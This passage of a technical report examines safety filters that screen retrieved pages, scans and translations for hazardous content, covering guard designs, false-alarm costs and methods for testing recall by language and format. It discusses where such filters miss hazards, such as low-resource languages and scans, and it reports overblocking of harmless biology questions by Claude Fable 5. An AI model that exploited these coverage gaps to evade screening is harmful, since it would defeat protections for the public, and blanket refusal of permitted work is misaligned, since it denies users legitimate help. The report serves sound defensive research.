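GuardTrace-VL beat the caption-based guards on all four sets, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that captions can't fully convey the visual evidence and that a guard needs the image itself. But unlike ReasoningShield, GuardTrace-VL had trained on examples made in much the same way as the test items, so the captions may not explain the whole gap of 0.035.

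The other rows of the table support converting images to captions. With captions, ReasoningShield, a text-only guard with 3 billion parameters, outscored GPT-5 and two multimodal guards that had the image. ReasoningShield specialises in checking written reasoning, which suggests that a classifier suited to the task matters more than direct access to the picture, at least when the caption is reasonable. On a separate test of reasoning without images, ReasoningShield scored 0.902 and GuardTrace-VL 0.881, another small loss on text for a guard that also handles images.

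The comparison probably overstates how well captions work for screening retrieved figures. In these items, the model's reasoning and answer often stated the harmful content in words, so the caption had less to convey. A filter that checks a flow diagram before the reader model has written anything has only the caption, and an ordinary caption would probably leave out some of the arrows and temperatures.

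Zhu and colleagues raise a similar objection about sound, arguing that transcribing speech before classifying it discards tone, urgency and background noise. Those cues matter for detecting threats and abuse, but much less for a lecture on brewing, where the instructions are in the words and on the slides.

### Reading the hazard inside the reader model

A developer can avoid both the router and the converter by training a probe on the reader model's activations. Results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind support this method on text, but the claim that it works on scanned pages and diagrams is still largely an inference.

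OmniGuard, a unified guard, transfers between media, which suggests that a model can represent harmful content in a similar way whether it comes as text, images or audio. If so, a probe trained on text might also detect harmful content in images.

SafeAtlas Guard is the closer comparison. After fine-tuning the main model, Wang and colleagues froze it and trained small classifiers on its internal state to reproduce the verdicts of the three guards that had judged their data. In the 8-billion-parameter version, these classifiers agreed with Qwen3Guard 87% of the time, with GuardReasoner-VL 81% and with Llama Guard 4 90%. A single internal state can therefore support several safety standards, so a developer could change the rules without replacing the model. But the main model's safety training had already included those verdicts, so an ordinary reader model might not represent the same distinctions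 as clearly.

A probe also has limits that the other designs don't. It needs access to the reader model's internals, which a company that only sells search results doesn't have, and the developer has to retrain it for each new reader model. It can act only after the reader model has processed the page, so to keep a hazardous page out of the conversation, the developer would have to run the model on the page separately first.

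### Using more than one design

These designs can be combined, and their errors are likely to differ. For the Finnish page, a developer could score the English version with the best hazard classifier, give the page image to a unified guard and act on the higher score. A router would be safer if it could add checks, such as a chemistry tool for a page with chemical structures, but not cancel the standard ones, because a misrouted page would then miss only an extra check.

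Disagreement between the checks can help identify harmful content. On two datasets with existing safety labels, Wang and colleagues found that the share of harmful items rose steadily across their five levels, from items that all three guards passed to items that all three flagged. A filter could send a page to a slower check whenever the conversion check and the unified guard disagree. This won't help when both wrongly score a page as harmless. Hazardous technical figures are a likely case, since the description of a drawing could be poor and a guard trained mostly on photographs could miss the same drawing.

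## What wider coverage costs

Running several checks on a page catches more hazardous content than running one, but it also blocks more harmless pages, uses more computing power, and requires someone to label examples for each check.

### False alarms when hazards are rare

Suppose a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens 1,000,000 retrieved pages, of which 100 are hazardous. It catches 95 hazardous pages and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900, so its precision is under 1%. If a reviewer needed five minutes per flag, checking all 10,094 would take about 840 hours.

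For half its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only 95 harmless pages, about one in 10,500. Raising recall can also block many more harmless pages. If a lower threshold raised recall from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, the filter would catch four more hazardous pages and block 9,999 more harmless ones, about 2,500 for each extra catch. That might be worth it for a weapons protocol that users could not get elsewhere, but hardly for facts the reader model could state without retrieval.

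Despite its low precision, the filter in this example lets through 99% of harmless pages, and a user who loses one page on a common subject can usually find another. But false alarms cluster in particular subjects. If all 9,999 fell on 20,000 pages about virology, the filter would block about half of those pages while its overall false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

Anthropic's tests show this clustering. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, so a developer can avoid some false alarms by using more computing power.

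More caution also doesn't always mean more false alarms. Google's added safeguard raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology prompts, but SecureBio found no change in how the model handled harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts that overcautious models refused were close to the boundary with dangerous knowledge, and SecureBio concludes that defining that boundary better could reduce the trade-off. However, attackers can cause false alarms deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers can make multimodal guards flag safe images.

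### How false alarms add up

Many remedies for coverage gaps add a check and act on the highest score. If a harmless page has to pass five independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one flags it is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

In the example of a million pages, the filter would then block about 49,000 harmless pages instead of 9,999. An agent that reads ten harmless pages would have a 39% chance of losing at least one. Real detectors probably flag some of the same harmless pages, which lowers the combined rate. If they all flagged the same ones, the rate would be 1%.

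A developer can bring the combined false positive rate back down to 1% by setting each detector's rate at 0.2%, but each one then catches fewer hazardous pages. Requiring two detectors to agree would instead cut the combined rate to about 0.1%, but it would let through any hazard that only one detector can recognise, such as a drawn molecule. The developer probably added that detector to catch such hazards.

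Another option is to average the scores. For conversations that reach its second stage, the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines the scores of a probe and a separate classifier, giving them nearly equal weight. Averaging makes sense when both can interpret the material. On a Finnish scan, including the score of a detector that can't read Finnish would lower a correct high score, so that detector should give no score.

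### What deployed classifiers have cost

In Anthropic's first measurements, published in January 2025, an early prototype that prioritized robustness refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and many more harmless training examples. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, a rise that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

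In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model alone refused 3.6% of queries. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals across all traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) compares four designs. The table shows each design's compute use as a percentage of the oldest design's, and the share of real traffic each refused.

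| Design | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that judges the answer with its prompt | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last design adds about 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic contrasts the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point rise of 2025, but its rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The new rate comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic without enforcing its decisions. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

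A developer without a cheap first stage would pay far more. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a second, equally capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of running the service.

All these figures are for conversations. Retrieved documents should take more compute to screen because agents read far more than they write. A 500-token answer may draw on 100 pages of 1,000 tokens each, and a separate classifier would have to read all 100,000 tokens.

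Closing coverage gaps also means sending more pages to the second stage. In Anthropic's third design, the small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and forwards about 10% of traffic. The cost per item, with the larger classifier's cost as the unit, is:

cost = 1/3 + share forwarded

That gives 0.43. If a filter forwarded another 20% of pages because they were scans or not in English, the cost would rise 46%, to 0.63. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so nearly all of the fourth design's cost comes from the 5.5% of traffic it forwards. Forwarding another 20% would make that design 4.6 times as expensive. If its total was about 1% of the cost of running the model, it would rise to about 5%, still well below the 2025 figure of 23.7%.

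### Computing cost and delay per page

Before a classifier can score some pages, other models have to convert them. A rough rule in *Constitutional Classifiers++* allows a comparison of the costs:

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, while a probe on a larger reader model needs about 377,000. The table shows what the rule gives for a page of 1,000 tokens, if its image takes up 1,500 tokens and its translation is as long as the original. The OCR model has 0.9 billion parameters, like PaddleOCR-VL, and the other models have 4 billion.

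| Check | Tokens processed | Operations (trillions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the reader model | 1,000 | 0.0004 |
| Text classifier | 1,000 | 8 |
| Guard that scores the page image | 1,500 | 12 |
| OCR, then text classifier | 3,500 | 12.5 |
| Translation, then text classifier | 3,000 | 24 |
| OCR, translation, then text classifier | 5,500 | 28.5 |

If one page in ten needed both OCR and translation, the average computation per page would rise by about a quarter, from 8 to 10 trillion operations. The size of the translation model matters much more than the number of steps. A model with 70 billion parameters, which a developer might need for a low-resource language, would use 280 trillion operations to translate one page. If one page in ten needed that model, the average page would take more than four times as much computation as with the text classifier alone.

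The operation counts probably understate the hardware time that OCR and translation need, because a model writes text one token at a time, which uses hardware less efficiently than reading does. Recordings take a lot of computing power because they contain so many images. At 1,500 tokens per slide, a guard would use as much computing power on a lecture's 40 slides as the text classifier uses on 60 pages.

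Conversion also takes time. Suppose classification takes 0.2 seconds, and OCR and translation take 5 seconds each. A filter can check ten search results at once, but if one is a Finnish scan, the full set isn't ready for 10.2 seconds. An agent that ran 30 such searches in a row would wait about five minutes. The filter could shorten the wait by releasing each page as it passes, but the agent may then finish its answer without the scan.

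Anthropic's classifiers avoid most of this delay on answers by scoring the text as the model writes it. A document filter can't do the same if it has to score every page before releasing a file. However, it can store its results for popular documents and reuse them until the documents or the filter's rules change.

### Labels and expert reviewers

Adding experts is harder than adding computing power. Fifteen specialists with doctoral-level expertise wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. A test set of that size for each combination of ten languages and four formats would need 21,680 items, all from people who understand both the hazard and the language. Translating the prompts would reduce the writing but not the expert review.

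The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing hazardous material in other languages takes technical expertise as well as native fluency, and that few people have both. Export-control laws can restrict who may handle the material and in which country, which may exclude some of those people. The material could also leak from any translator, translation service or labelling platform that receives it. The Forum's advice is about testing AI models, but training a hazard classifier requires the same kind of material.

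Synthetic training examples like Anthropic's reduce the need for experts, who can instead work on the rules that the examples follow. The rules also have to describe harmless content. In the 2025 work, adding synthetic harmless examples improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers could then separate harmful from harmless content more precisely.

Writing good rules also takes time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for one classifier with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained and tested it. Extending the classifier to Thai would still require someone to check that model-generated Thai examples resemble what Thai scientists write.

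### Who loses access

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how putting caution first affects users. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier flags a biology request, the less capable Opus 5 answers it instead. At launch, this happened to almost all biology questions, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

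NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes users' complaints about blocked questions on mitochondria and on how caterpillars become butterflies. In August, Anthropic loosened the rules and reported that biology requests went to Opus 5 about 85% less often in its tests. By the new rules, most of the earlier interventions had been unnecessary.

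Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

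Fable 5's users at least got an answer from another model. A filter that blocks a page may leave the user with nothing, and the user may not know a page is missing. A notice that the filter withheld a page would let a scientist appeal, but would also help someone testing the filter's limits.

Speakers of poorly covered languages would probably lose the most. Suppose a classifier reaches 95% recall with a false positive rate of 1% in English but 30% in Khmer. A developer who requires 95% recall in every language would block three out of ten harmless Khmer pages. An English speaker who loses a page of safety advice on pesticide poisoning has hundreds of others, while a Khmer speaker may have only a few. Some classifiers also learn to treat unfamiliar script as a sign of harm, as an early version of HaloGuard did.

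The same errors could also lead a developer to investigate harmless users if it counts flagged pages when deciding which accounts to investigate. A Khmer-speaking agronomist who opens 20 harmless pages would get about six flags, while an English-speaking colleague would probably get none. The developer should allow for the false positive rate in each language before treating repeated flags as evidence of misuse.

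### Cheaper arrangements

#### Tiers of languages

Developers can't give every language the same attention, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers for testing. The first tier would get full testing, and developers would choose its languages by factors such as how many people speak them, whether people who pose a risk use them, the variety of language families and scripts, and the available data. The second tier would get basic testing, and the third would get a minimum level of safety and some targeted research.

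A filter could follow the same plan. First-tier languages would get their own labelled examples and thresholds. The filter would translate second-tier pages into English, which takes more computing power per page but far less expert time. For the third tier, the developer might rely mainly on checking the reader model's answer, which will often be in a better-covered language.

Under this arrangement, the filter has lower recall in the third tier. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can exploit any language, even one that few people ordinarily use, and recommends wider language coverage in tests of deliberate attacks. The filter's tiers should also depend on how well the reader model understands each language, so the developer has to review them with every new reader model.

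#### Stricter checks after a first suspicious sign

A filter can run checks that take little compute on every page and save OCR, translation and low thresholds for sessions that have already raised some concern, such as a worrying request or a page that scored just below the threshold. Suppose these sessions contain 1% of the million pages and 80 of the 100 hazardous ones. The strict checks then cover 10,000 pages. At the same recall and false positive rate as before, they catch 76 hazardous pages and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones, for a precision of 43%.

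The other 20 hazardous pages get only the lightweight checks. They are likely to include the cases the filter already handles badly, because a harmless-sounding request followed by a scan gives no sign of trouble. To miss fewer of them, the filter should still hold back unreadable pages for a closer look, whatever has happened in the session.

Following a whole session also requires keeping records of it, which conflicts with contracts that bar the provider from storing anything. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one answer, a planned safeguard system for businesses that would keep the data in cloud storage controlled entirely by the customer.

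#### Trusted access for verified researchers

A developer can also set different limits for different people. BioTIER includes 149 prompts on dual-use research that a model should answer for verified researchers but refuse for the public, and 249 that it should refuse for everyone. OpenAI planned a program for ChatGPT agent that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers on dual-use biology while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI considers a customer's biosafety and security controls and intended use before granting access. Anthropic announced a biology access program developed with the US government alongside Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

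Trusted access would let a verified virologist read the methods section of a paper that the filter withholds from the public. This could reduce the harm from false alarms without lowering recall for everyone else. However, vetting takes time and favours people at well-known institutions. An independent researcher, a student or a small laboratory in a country where the developer cannot check credentials may have equally good reasons to read the paper. The developer also has to guard against stolen accounts and verified users who misuse their access.

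Trusted access works only if the filter can distinguish dual-use research from weapons material. If a classifier can identify a Thai page as virology but can't make that distinction, the developer must either release all such pages to a verified Thai virologist or withhold them all. A developer that vets researchers therefore still needs a classifier that works in Thai.

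## Measuring recall by language and format

To measure how often a filter misses hazardous Thai scans, a developer needs Thai scans that experts have already judged hazardous. For a filter against biological weapons, a test set of 200 such documents in each language and format would be very dangerous to hold, because experts would have selected, checked and translated the documents, and anyone who stole them could read them without getting past a filter.

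Developers can avoid building such a collection in four ways, each of which depends on an assumption.

| Method | What the filter is tested on | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-in topic | Documents on a harmless subject, such as brewing | A gap on brewing predicts the gap on the hazardous subject |
| Proxy set | Published questions close to hazardous knowledge | The filter treats near-hazardous items much like hazardous ones |
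| Paired documents | One text in several languages and formats | A converted text is as hard to catch as an original in that form |
| Sealed test | Hazardous documents held by an outside body | The body's documents resemble those that agents retrieve |

A developer can combine these methods, for example by making the paired documents about brewing.

### Brewing in place of the hazard

The developer builds a second filter with the same design as the real one but trains it to catch brewing instructions. It uses the same extraction software, the same kind of first stage and a classifier of the same size. Nobody has to guard the test documents, and any brewer who reads Finnish can check the Finnish labels.

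Researchers who study how to keep knowledge out of models already use stand-in topics, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses chemistry in place of hazardous dual-use knowledge, and history and law in place of ordinary knowledge. Its test questions are professional translations of English exam questions.

That contrast is too easy for testing a filter, because chemistry hardly resembles history. A real filter has to distinguish a hazardous protocol from legitimate work on the same organism. The brewing test therefore needs harmless documents that are hard to distinguish from brewing recipes, such as bread recipes, beer reviews and histories of breweries. Without them, recall will look too high in every form, and the gap between forms may also look too small, since a few misread words seldom change an easy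 decision.

Some causes of a gap in recall should carry over from brewing to any other subject. A plain scan has no text layer whatever it describes, and OCR accuracy depends mainly on the script and the print. Gaps caused by training data may not carry over, because the brewing classifier could learn from thousands of real Finnish recipes, while the hazard classifier may have had only a few synthetic Finnish examples. The developer should limit the brewing classifier to the same number and kind of examples as the hazard classifier.

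The best check on the assumption is to repeat the test with other harmless topics. If scans lower recall by 15 to 22 points for brewing, beekeeping, pottery and dyeing, a similar drop on the hazardous subject is plausible. If the drop ranges from 5 to 50 points, the brewing result is little help in predicting the drop for any other subject. There seems to be no such published comparison for retrieval hazard filters.

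### Published proxy sets

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid including the most hazardous knowledge, they asked about earlier steps towards it, related subjects and parts of it.

Li and colleagues also tested whether scores on the public questions predict scores on the hazardous ones. While writing the biosecurity questions, they had removed 122 that contained sensitive information and kept them as a private set. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after Li and colleagues trained them to lose hazardous knowledge.

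This is fairly good evidence that the questions measure what a model knows, at least in biosecurity, but it is weaker evidence about filters. The questions were deliberately written to stop just short of the most hazardous material, so the share of them that a filter flags is not its recall.

The difference between two forms of the same questions is more informative. If a filter flags 65% of the questions when they are English text but only 40% when they are scans, scanning clearly lowers its recall. But the gap may be smaller for the worst documents. A borderline question may score just above the threshold, so that a few misread words push it below, while an openly hazardous document may still score high despite such errors.

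Public questions can also end up in a classifier's training data, which would raise its score without making it better on new documents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translating the questions doesn't remove this problem, since a model trained on the English version may do better on the translation too.

### One text in many forms

If a filter catches fewer Finnish brewing pages than English ones, it may work less well in Finnish, or the Finnish pages may be vaguer. Paired documents rule out the second explanation. The developer takes 200 English brewing texts, commissions Finnish translations, and turns both versions into web pages, scans, tables and recordings. Every version contains the same brewing instructions, so any difference in recall comes from the language or format, or from the translation or conversion.

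Matched texts already exist for ordinary subjects. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) used 100 news documents available in eight languages through human translation, including Hindi, Swahili and Bengali. The paper studied unlearning, which is further training that makes a model lose particular knowledge.

One of their experiments suggests testing each script separately. They trained a model to forget certain facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. On one such question, the model's probability for the correct answer fell from 0.538 to under 0.001. When the same question was written in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The experiment concerns a model's memory, but a classifier trained on Hindi in one script could likewise do badly on the other.

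The weakness of paired documents is that conversions are often cleaner than real documents. In the 58-model test of document parsing, real photographs and photocopies lowered scores far more than simulated wear did. A developer should therefore print some of the pages and photograph or photocopy them.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated test items keep traces of English phrasing and can shift in meaning, and it recommends items by native writers. The legal context can change too. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by national AI institutes that included a request for help with breaking copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The team that checked the Cantonese answers applied Canadian law, under which the poem had been out of copyright since 2016, so the request no longer involved anything illegal.

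Native-written material is scarce. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of safety and 10 of general ability. Native writers produced all the data in only eight of the 37, while 25 mix native, translated and synthetic data. Only three cover anything besides text. Low-resource languages are the main subject of nine of the ten ability benchmarks but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks, so the people and methods for collecting native text often already exist for languages that lack safety tests.

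A developer could combine a large paired set with a smaller native-written set in each language. If the filter catches 80% of translated Finnish recipes and 65% of native ones, the translations are probably too easy to catch, and the Finnish results from the paired set need correcting.

### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, an outside body holds real hazardous documents, runs the developer's filter on them and reports only the scores. The developer never receives the documents, so it can't leak them or train on them. The body has to run the filter on its own computers, because sending the documents to the developer's servers would give the developer access to them.

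Anthropic used a related arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and generated test prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels.

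The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test had more than 300 prompts. Since the overall accuracy was 96.2%, about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning, which is roughly 220 out of 300. That leaves about 80 harmless prompts, few enough that a classifier with an actual false positive rate of just under 4% could still flag none of them.

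Real conversations were harder to classify than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A later step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. Anthropic gives no results by language or format.

Anthropic wrote the prompts for the nuclear test itself, so the test wasn't sealed and Anthropic could study the errors and improve the classifier between rounds. A developer that receives only scores might learn that its filter misses half of the Thai scans, but not why. The outside body could help by reporting the stage at which each miss happened, such as extraction or classification, without revealing the document.

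A developer can also overfit to a sealed test by submitting many versions of its filter and keeping the one with the best score. The body should limit the number of submissions and regularly replace some of the documents. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that national AI safety and security institutes are well placed to bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities for such work.

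### How many documents a test needs

Suppose a filter catches 190 of 200 brewing texts as English web pages and 150 of the same 200 as scans. Its measured recall is 95% on web pages and 75% on scans. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of items)

This gives a margin of error of about 3 points for the web pages and 6 points for the scans, so the 20-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

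The formula fails when a filter misses nothing in the sample, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 items would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no misses in 300 items therefore puts the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, while finding none in 30 items only puts it below about 10%.

Pairing helps most when the gap is small. Suppose a filter catches 150 of 200 hazardous scans with OCR system A and 140 of 200 with system B. If the systems read different scans, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both systems read the same 200 scans, and the filter catches 138 with both, 12 only with A and 2 only with B. Only the 14 scans on which the results differ affect the comparison, and the margin shrinks to under 4 points.

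These margins assume that the items are independent. If the 200 scans are 20 pages from each of 10 manuals, pages from the same manual will tend to succeed or fail together. The effective number of items is then:

effective number = items / (1 + (items per source − 1) × correlation)

If the 200 pages are 20 from each of 10 manuals, and pages from the same manual have a correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information as 30 independent pages. The margin of error on a recall of 75% then grows from 6 points to more than 15. One page from each of 100 manuals would be a better test.

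Testing twelve languages in six formats means covering 72 combinations, which at 200 items each requires 14,400 items. WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, cost over $200,000 to build, or about $48 per question. At that price, 14,400 items would cost nearly $700,000, and a full document takes longer to write and check than a multiple-choice question.

Pairing reduces the work because the developer needs only 200 original texts and 2,200 translations, and software can make many of the other versions. Because all 14,400 items come from only 200 texts, they show how the filter handles each language and format but not how well it covers the subject.

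A developer can also test in two rounds. The first uses 50 items per combination, or 3,600 in all. At a recall of 75%, this gives a margin of error of about 12 points, which is enough to reveal a large gap. The second uses 200 new items for each combination that looked weak. The items need to be new because some of the 72 combinations will have looked weak by chance.

Every combination also needs harmless documents. Mustafa and Wu recommend testing for false positives as thoroughly as for missed harms in every language. Showing that the false positive rate is below 1% takes at least 300 harmless documents per combination, or 21,600 in total, but anyone can collect and check these without special precautions.

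### Separating the language from the document

A low score in Thai can mean that Thai is hard for the system, that the Thai items are hard, or that a few items went wrong in translation. Zhang and colleagues, whose refusal results showed that some models are least safe in English, separated these causes with item response theory. The method, from educational testing, estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

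In their version, the test-takers are AI models and a correct answer is a safe one. The model has this form:

chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θ is the AI model's general ability to answer safely, and δ adjusts it for one language.
- β is how hard the prompt is in English.
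- γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general.
- τ is how much harder this one prompt is in this one language, beyond what γ explains.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose α is 1, δ is 0, θ is 2 and β is 1. In English, where γ and τ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe answer is σ(1), or 73%. If the prompt is in Thai and γ is 0.5, the chance falls to 62%. If this particular prompt also has a τ of 1, perhaps because of a bad translation, it falls to 38%. A raw failure rate would mix all of these effects.

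γ is hard to tell apart from τ. If every prompt were one unit harder in Thai, γ could be 1 and every τ 0, or γ could be 0 and every τ 1. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues choose 40 anchor prompts, whose difficulty changes least between languages, and keep their τ close to zero. They also assume that most other values of τ are near zero unless the data show otherwise.

The method predicted results in new languages well. For a language left out entirely, it gave a safe answer a higher probability than an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Predictions based on each language's past failure rate did no better than chance, because a left-out language had no past rate to use. The method did less well on a new family of models, ranking such pairs correctly 83.4% of the time. Looking up how often other models had failed on the same prompt in the same language ranked them correctly 86.3% of the time.

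#### Whether the method could serve classifiers

In principle, the method transfers easily. Hazard classifiers replace the AI models, hazardous documents replace the prompts, and a flag counts as a correct answer. Each combination of language and format then has its own γ. A high τ would point to individual documents that fail in one form, and a native speaker could check them. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 30 prompts that had perfect translations but an extreme τ, and the speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

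But estimating ability takes many test-takers. Zhang and colleagues had 61 model configurations and ten answers to each prompt, while a developer usually has one filter, which typically gives a document the same score every time. The developer could add older versions of the filter and publicly available guards as test-takers, but the results would then partly reflect those systems.

The anchors could also fail. Zhang and colleagues tested their selection method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had changed. It worked well when some prompts became harder and others easier. When half of the prompts became harder and none became easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had changed, which is worse than picking at random. Scanning would often produce this one-sided pattern, since OCR errors mostly make a document harder to recognise.

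The method also assumes that one general ability explains most of the results. That held clearly for refusals on MultiJail but only barely on XSafety. It seems less likely for filters, because one may handle scans well and Finnish badly while another does the reverse. A filter that extracts no text from a scan will fail every time, regardless of the document's difficulty, so the developer should measure extraction separately and apply the method only to documents that reach the classifier.

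A developer with one filter could answer most of the same questions with paired documents and a plain table of recall by form. The method would be more useful to an outside body that tests many companies' filters, especially if each filter receives a different set of documents.

### When a model labels the documents

In a paired test, the developer knows which documents are hazardous because people chose the originals. Real search results are unlabeled, and having experts read thousands of pages in every language is expensive, so a developer may instead use a language model to label each page.

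Vij and colleagues report a study in which institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two models in ten languages. A third model and human annotators both judged whether each answer was acceptable. The third model's judgements differed most from the annotators' in Japanese and Telugu.

| Language | Judge model and humans disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less |
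| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Disagreement doesn't simply follow how much text a language has online, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge model often accepted. The Cantonese annotators found that the model also accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas without giving detailed steps. Most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds on a second reading, so some of the disagreement may be human error.

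Zhang and colleagues found better agreement with a newer judge, GPT-5.2, which matched two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of 300 answers. But there were only 30 answers per language, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for most languages. Native speakers took part in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, which were among the four languages with the lowest agreement after allowing for chance. Machine translation may have hidden difficult cases from the evaluators in the other languages, which could partly explain the very high agreement there.

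An unreliable judge can make a filter's recall look better than it is. Suppose a search returns 100 hazardous Japanese pages and the filter catches 70, so its recall is 70%. The judge recognises only 80 of these pages as hazardous, and the filter also missed 18 of the other 20. The filter caught 68 of the 80, so its measured recall is 85%. This overlap is likely if the filter and the judge have similar weaknesses in Japanese.

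The Frontier Model Forum advises checking judge models separately for each language and cultural context before relying on them. To measure recall, the check must also cover pages that both the judge and the filter passed as harmless, because hazardous pages that both missed would otherwise go uncounted. Hazardous pages are rare, so a random sample would contain almost none. Experts could instead read a sample of the pages that either system scored just below its threshold, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

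### Keeping the test items safe

WMDP gives the most detailed public account of handling sensitive items. Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any question they considered sensitive and immediately dropped every flagged question. Two more experts then reviewed each question in biology and chemistry, which caused the most concern. Before publication, outside lawyers helped the team check the set against US export-control rules.

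The main U.S. export control rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. Such rules can restrict who handles an item, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a test in several languages may need extra legal advice and separate handling procedures for each country.

Translation creates extra copies of every item, which is why the Forum warns about leaks through unvetted translators and outside services. Running a translation model on the developer's own secure computers avoids outside services, but native speakers with clearance still have to correct its output. For the Cantonese part of the joint test, a native speaker had to correct the translations extensively because the software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin.

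Labelling instructions can be as sensitive as the items, since they describe exactly what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues published the prompt they used to label documents on their proxy subjects but redacted its list of criteria. Readers can still see how the labelling worked, including the instruction to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID. SecureBio gives its BioTIER prompts only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request them.

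The Forum recommends reporting results by language, script, type of harm and disagreement between raters, instead of as one overall score. Mustafa and Wu also favour separate figures for each language. But a public table of a filter's recall in 72 combinations would show attackers which ones to try. The developer and the outside body need the full table. The public could get the test method, the number of items and a list of the languages and formats tested. Developers could publish the detailed figures for a gap once they have closed it.
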